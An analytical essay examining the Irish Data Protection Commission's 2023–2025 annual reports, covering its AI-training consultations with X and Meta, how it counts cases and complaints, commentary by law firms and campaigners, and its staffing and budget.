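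But the DPC can run an inquiry alongside a consultation, and it has done so only with some companies. X refused to cooperate in 2024 and now faces an inquiry into the lawfulness of its training. Meta cooperated, and none of the new inquiries the DPC lists for 2024 and 2025 concerns Meta's AI training, despite noyb's complaints. This makes sense as a way to reward cooperation, but it is a poor way to settle the law, because whether a company may train on someone's public posts does not depend on whether it cooperates with its regulator.

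The DPC and noyb also define success differently. The DPC entered its AI work for an award from the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, and wrote in its entry that its strategy had "facilitated responsible, data protection focussed, innovation" (Data Protection Commission, 2025). noyb judges the DPC by whether it enforces the law, so launching a product with better safeguards is not a success if the underlying use of data is illegal.

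In late 2026 the DPC took a position on the legality of AI training without an inquiry. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents and similar tools could read. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), published on 4 December, says that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR". The companies, which the DPC does not name, committed to dropping it. The statement is much clearer than anything in the annual reports' entries on X or Meta, though it is not a formal decision and carries no fine.

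It also makes the limits of the consultation process a weaker explanation for the DPC's silence on public posts. The DPC may have treated private messages differently because they are an easier case. The senders did not publish them, and the person on the other end may not know that an agent is reading them. On training in general, the DPC used the same statement to remind people of their right to opt out and to encourage them to look up how to do so with each company.

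## What the reports count and how they have been read

The DPC's statistics do not show how much of its work concerns AI. In its 2023 and 2024 reports, the DPC sorts its consultations by sector and its complaints by legal issue, and neither list has a category for AI. In the 2024 report, the DPC mentions complaints about X's training of Grok (p. 85) but does not say how many there were. Freedom of information requests can't easily provide these figures. Of the 39 requests that the DPC received in 2024, 28 fell outside the law's scope.

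The nearest published figures are these:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision engagements | 751 | 757 | 1,222 |
| of which multinational technology | 391 (52%) | 421 (56%) | 498 (41%) |
| Supervision meetings | 250 | 291 | 280 |
| New cases | 11,200 | 11,091 | 16,160 |
| of which sent to complaint handling | 2,600 (23%) | 2,673 (24%) | 3,385 (21%) |
| Cases concluded | 11,147 | 10,510 | 11,734 |
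| Budget (€ million) | 26.4 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| Staff at the end of the year | 213 | 251 | 295 |

### Consultations with technology companies

Multinational technology is the largest category of supervision engagement in all three years. It presumably includes the talks with Google, X and Meta, but it also includes a lot of work unrelated to AI. In its 2023 report, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes five pieces of work with technology companies, and only the one on Google's chatbot Bard is mainly about AI. The others concern tagging on Instagram, the privacy statement for Windows 10, Meta's camera glasses and the way companies answer police requests for user data. AI is the subject of three of the six pieces of work described in the 2024 report and five of the six in the 2025 report. The DPC chose which work to describe, so these counts are better evidence of what it wanted to publicise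 than of how its staff spent their time.

Some AI work also falls outside the technology category. In 2024 the DPC advised the Irish police on facial recognition. In 2025 it asked supermarkets about their use of AI to process images and gave an online session on AI to a group of charities. It probably counted these under law enforcement, the private sector and charities.

The technology category also isn't limited to dealings with companies. In its 2025 report (p. 72), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) classes only 352 of the 498 engagements as "directly related to tech companies". It does not describe the other 146, though some may have been exchanges with other regulators. The DPC initiated 200 of the 352 and the companies initiated 152. If the DPC can record who initiated an engagement, it could presumably also record whether the engagement was about AI.

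It is also unclear how much work one engagement represents. The DPC's talks with Meta about training lasted more than a year, while those with Etsy about a customer-service chatbot took a few months. The tables do not show whether each counted as one engagement. Between 2024 and 2025, engagements rose by 61% while supervision meetings fell slightly. Many of the additional engagements may therefore have been small.

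The percentages can mislead too. Technology's share of engagements fell from 56% to 41% in 2025, although the number of technology engagements rose by 18%, because the DPC engaged far more with other sectors, including charities (up from 30 engagements to 191) and public bodies (up from 40 to 162).

The 2023 report gives two further figures on technology companies (p. 10). The DPC's technology supervision team held 100 meetings that year, some with companies and some with other regulators, and "brought about the postponement or revision" of four planned projects by internet platforms. The second figure is more informative because it counts results. Bard was presumably one of the four projects, but the DPC does not list them, so we can't tell how many involved AI. The summaries of the next two reports have no equivalent figure, although Meta's 2024 pause and Riot Games' changes to its voice-recording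 tool would have been obvious candidates for inclusion.

### Cases are not complaints

The DPC's statistics count a contact as a case if it needs more than a first reply. For example, one person might write to ask how to keep her Facebook posts out of Meta's training data, and another to say that Meta ignored her after she filled in its objection form. Both letters may become cases, but only the second is a complaint. The DPC checks whether a letter concerns the sender's own data and a possible breach of their rights, and whether another country's regulator should deal with it. About a quarter of new cases in 2023 and 2024, and a fifth in 2025, went on to complaint handling.

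The DPC does not always keep to this distinction. A chart in the 2024 report (p. 22) gives "Total complaints received" as 11,091, which is the number of cases. The same chart shows 8,418 "amicable resolutions", which is exactly the total minus the 2,673 cases sent to complaint handling. The figure therefore seems to count every case that did not become a formal complaint, including requests for advice that involved no dispute. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, repeated the figure of 11,091 complaints in its summary of the report.

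The mistake matters more for 2025, when the number of new cases jumped. In the foreword to that year's report, Des Hogan writes that complaints increased by 45%, but that is the increase in cases. The number sent to complaint handling rose by 27%. There were 5,069 more cases but only 712 more complaints, equal to 14% of the increase in cases.

These totals include complaints about AI but don't count them separately, because the DPC classifies complaints by the right or rule at issue. The largest group concerns access requests, in which people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. A complaint about X's AI training would more likely fall under "fair processing", which covers whether an organisation used data properly. That group grew from 348 complaints in 2023 to about 450 in 2024 (17% of the total), while complaints overall hardly increased. The disputes over Grok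 and Meta AI may have contributed to this growth, but so could complaints about any other use of personal data.

The DPC probably did not register thousands of formal complaints about X's training in 2024, judging by its figures for cross-border complaints. It received 156 valid cross-border complaints in 2023 about companies for which it is the lead authority. Its running total of such complaints since 2018 then grew from 1,459 to 1,612 during 2024, an increase of about 150 for all companies and subjects together. The number of people who objected could still be much larger, because complaints made to other regulators can take time to reach the DPC and many people annoyed by the training may have only switched off the setting.

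### Complaints written with AI

The counting became harder in 2025 when, as Hogan noted in his foreword, many people used AI tools to prepare their complaints. Someone might use a chatbot to draft a complaint that isn't about AI, such as one about a former employer's refusal to release their personnel file. Someone else might write a complaint about Grok without using AI.

The DPC gives no number for either kind in the foreword or in the chapters on complaints and supervision. It also doesn't explain how it recognises a letter written with AI. Recognising one is difficult when people edit the text or use a chatbot only to improve their English.

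Some of its other figures fit the idea that AI contributed to the rise. Complaints about access requests, which follow a standard form and are easy for a chatbot to draft, rose 40%, from 914 to 1,280. Phone calls, for which a chatbot is less useful, fell slightly, from 6,751 to 6,654. According to the DPC, most access complaints arise from another dispute, such as one with an employer or over poor customer service. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with such a dispute may well learn for the first time that they can demand their data.

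The rise in cases may have other causes. Problems with social media accounts were among the most common subjects people raised with the DPC in 2025, but were not in its top five in 2024. Many of these problems fell outside the GDPR. If more people were locked out of their accounts, for example, the number of cases would increase whether or not anyone used a chatbot. The DPC's account of AI-written complaints is plausible, but its statistics can't show how much of the rise is due to such complaints.

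The DPC accepts that these tools can help people write clear, well-organised letters, but warns that the complaints they generate are often inaccurate or invalid. For instance, a chatbot might draft a demand that a hospital "correct" an old diagnosis. The right to rectification covers facts, and the DPC considers a diagnosis a professional opinion that usually has to stay on file, even if doctors later revise it. Such a complaint takes the DPC time to read and does not help the patient. However, complaints that passed the DPC's first check also rose by 27%, so at least some of the additional letters were worthwhile.

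### How lawyers, journalists and campaigners read the reports

Law firms publish much of the commentary on the annual reports, usually as short summaries for clients. Their summaries of the 2023 report concentrated on fines and volumes. ByrneWallace Shields' *DPC 2023 Annual Report* (2024) has "more complaints, queries and record fines" in its headline. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2023 Annual Report* also emphasises record fines and mentions that 44 people joined the DPC's staff. However, 24 people left in the same year, and the total rose by only 17.

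AI appears in these summaries mainly as a subject for consultation. Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2023* highlights the DPC's plan to monitor AI closely and to work through the European regulators' ChatGPT taskforce. A year later, Arthur Cox described the DPC's "ongoing engagement with technology companies" over training data. The practical lesson for clients is to approach the DPC early, with their risk assessments ready.

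That is sound advice, and the Bard case supports it. But many of these firms advise the companies that the DPC regulates. Matheson, which wrote the summary of the 2024 report on Mondaq, counts seven of the top ten global technology brands among its clients. A lawyer for such a company wants to know how to get a product launched, and these summaries rarely discuss whether the DPC should have allowed the launch at all.

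One of the most prominent statistics in this commentary has circular sourcing. The headline claim in *Ireland*, a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog, is that the DPC issued 87% of all GDPR fines in the EU in 2023. The DPC's annual report gives this figure, but a footnote credits it to a DLA Piper survey.

The press also concentrated on fines and on the DPC's appeal for more money. Fines are a poor guide to the DPC's work on AI. It imposed €1.55 billion in fines in 2023 and €652 million in 2024, none of it for training AI models. The large fines in 2024 were for LinkedIn's targeted advertising and Meta's security failures. The DPC's court case against X ended without a fine, so it does not appear in these totals.

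Euronews made a different kind of mistake when it wrote that the DPC had "ordered" Meta to halt its AI training in 2024. The DPC writes in its annual report (p. 86) that it requested a pause and that Meta agreed voluntarily. An order is a formal use of legal power, which a company can challenge in court and must obey unless it wins. Meta could have refused the request, as X refused a similar one the following month. Calling the request an order overstates how forceful the DPC was and hides how much its approach depends on companies' cooperation.

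Campaigners have said a lot about the X and Meta cases but much less about the annual reports. One exception is *Irish Big Tech enforcement in 2023* (2024), which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, published on the day the 2023 report came out. The publication does not mention AI. In it, ICCL complains that other European regulators had overruled the DPC and made it act more strongly against WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and TikTok, and that more than half of the DPC's infringement decisions against large technology companies had taken over four years.

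ICCL's criticism is relevant to the 87% figure. The DPC can fairly say that it imposed most of Europe's GDPR fines in 2023, but more than three quarters of its total that year came from a single €1.2 billion fine against Meta. The DPC had resisted imposing that fine, and the other regulators ordered it to do so.

ICCL also proposed judging the new commissioners by whether the next report showed faster inquiries, more robust decisions and fewer conflicts with other regulators. Conflicts did become rarer, since no regulator objected to any of the four large inquiries that the DPC completed in 2024. The evidence on speed is less encouraging. The DPC had 89 inquiries open at the end of both 2023 and 2024, and one of its large decisions in 2024 concerned data breaches from 2018. ICCL's test covers only inquiries, so it does not assess the quality of the DPC's consultations on AI.

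Academics and politicians seem to have written little about the reports. Irish politicians do take an interest in the DPC, which received 28 parliamentary questions and nine letters from elected representatives in 2024. The DPC does not report how many of these were about AI.

### The case for more staff and money

In the foreword to the 2024 report (p. 6), Hogan argues that the DPC needs further budget increases to hire more people, because its existing work is growing and it has new duties under EU digital laws, above all the AI Act. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, whether or not they use personal data.

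Ireland has designated the DPC as a fundamental rights body under the Act, so the DPC can demand the documents that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems when it needs them for its own work. If it received complaints about a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, it could use this power to see how the developer had tested the tool. When Hogan wrote the foreword, there was also a proposal to give the DPC the much larger job of market surveillance authority. These authorities check whether AI systems comply with the Act and can have them withdrawn from sale.

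The DPC does not estimate how many people either role would need. In 2024 it appointed a deputy commissioner to cover the AI Act, who is also responsible for the European Data Protection Board and international affairs. Outsiders therefore can't work out what the Act costs the DPC. In the foreword to the 2025 report, Hogan did not repeat the appeal for money.

The case figures support him better than the AI Act does. In 2023 the DPC received 53 more cases than it concluded. The gap grew to 581 in 2024 and 4,426 in 2025. Of the new cases in 2025, 6,725 were still open at the end of the year. The DPC says the increase has directly affected its response times. If people keep using chatbots to write to it, the number of letters could keep growing much faster than the number of staff who read them.

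But the DPC has already grown from 213 staff at the start of 2024 to 295 at the end of 2025, an increase of 38%. It concluded only 5% more cases in 2025 than in 2023. This does not prove that the new staff were unproductive, since recruits need training, many employees work on inquiries or consultations instead of individual cases, and the DPC reports that the documents people send have become longer and more complex. Still, the government could reasonably ask for evidence of what the additional staff have achieved before it pays for more.

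The budget has grown more slowly than the staff. It rose by about 10% between 2023 and 2025, from €26.4 million to €29.1 million, and the part for pay rose by 13%. It is not obvious how the DPC paid for 38% more people. Some of the new staff joined partway through a year, and the DPC may have had money for posts it had not yet filled. If so, its current workforce will cost more over a full year, and part of any future increase will go on keeping the people it already has. (The published figures also contain small errors. The DPC puts the 2024 increase at €2.047 million, but the totals in its own reports differ by €1.762 million.)

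The DPC does not keep the fines it imposes, so large fines do not mean it is well funded. Fines also take a long time to arrive. In 2024 the DPC collected only €582,500, equal to about 2% of its budget.

Better statistics would help the DPC support its requests for resources. The European Data Protection Board has started a project to collect uniform figures on the work of all its members, partly to support such requests, and the DPC backs it. If the Board included a category for AI, the Irish government could compare the DPC's AI workload with that of other regulators, most of which do not supervise Google, Meta and X for the whole EU.
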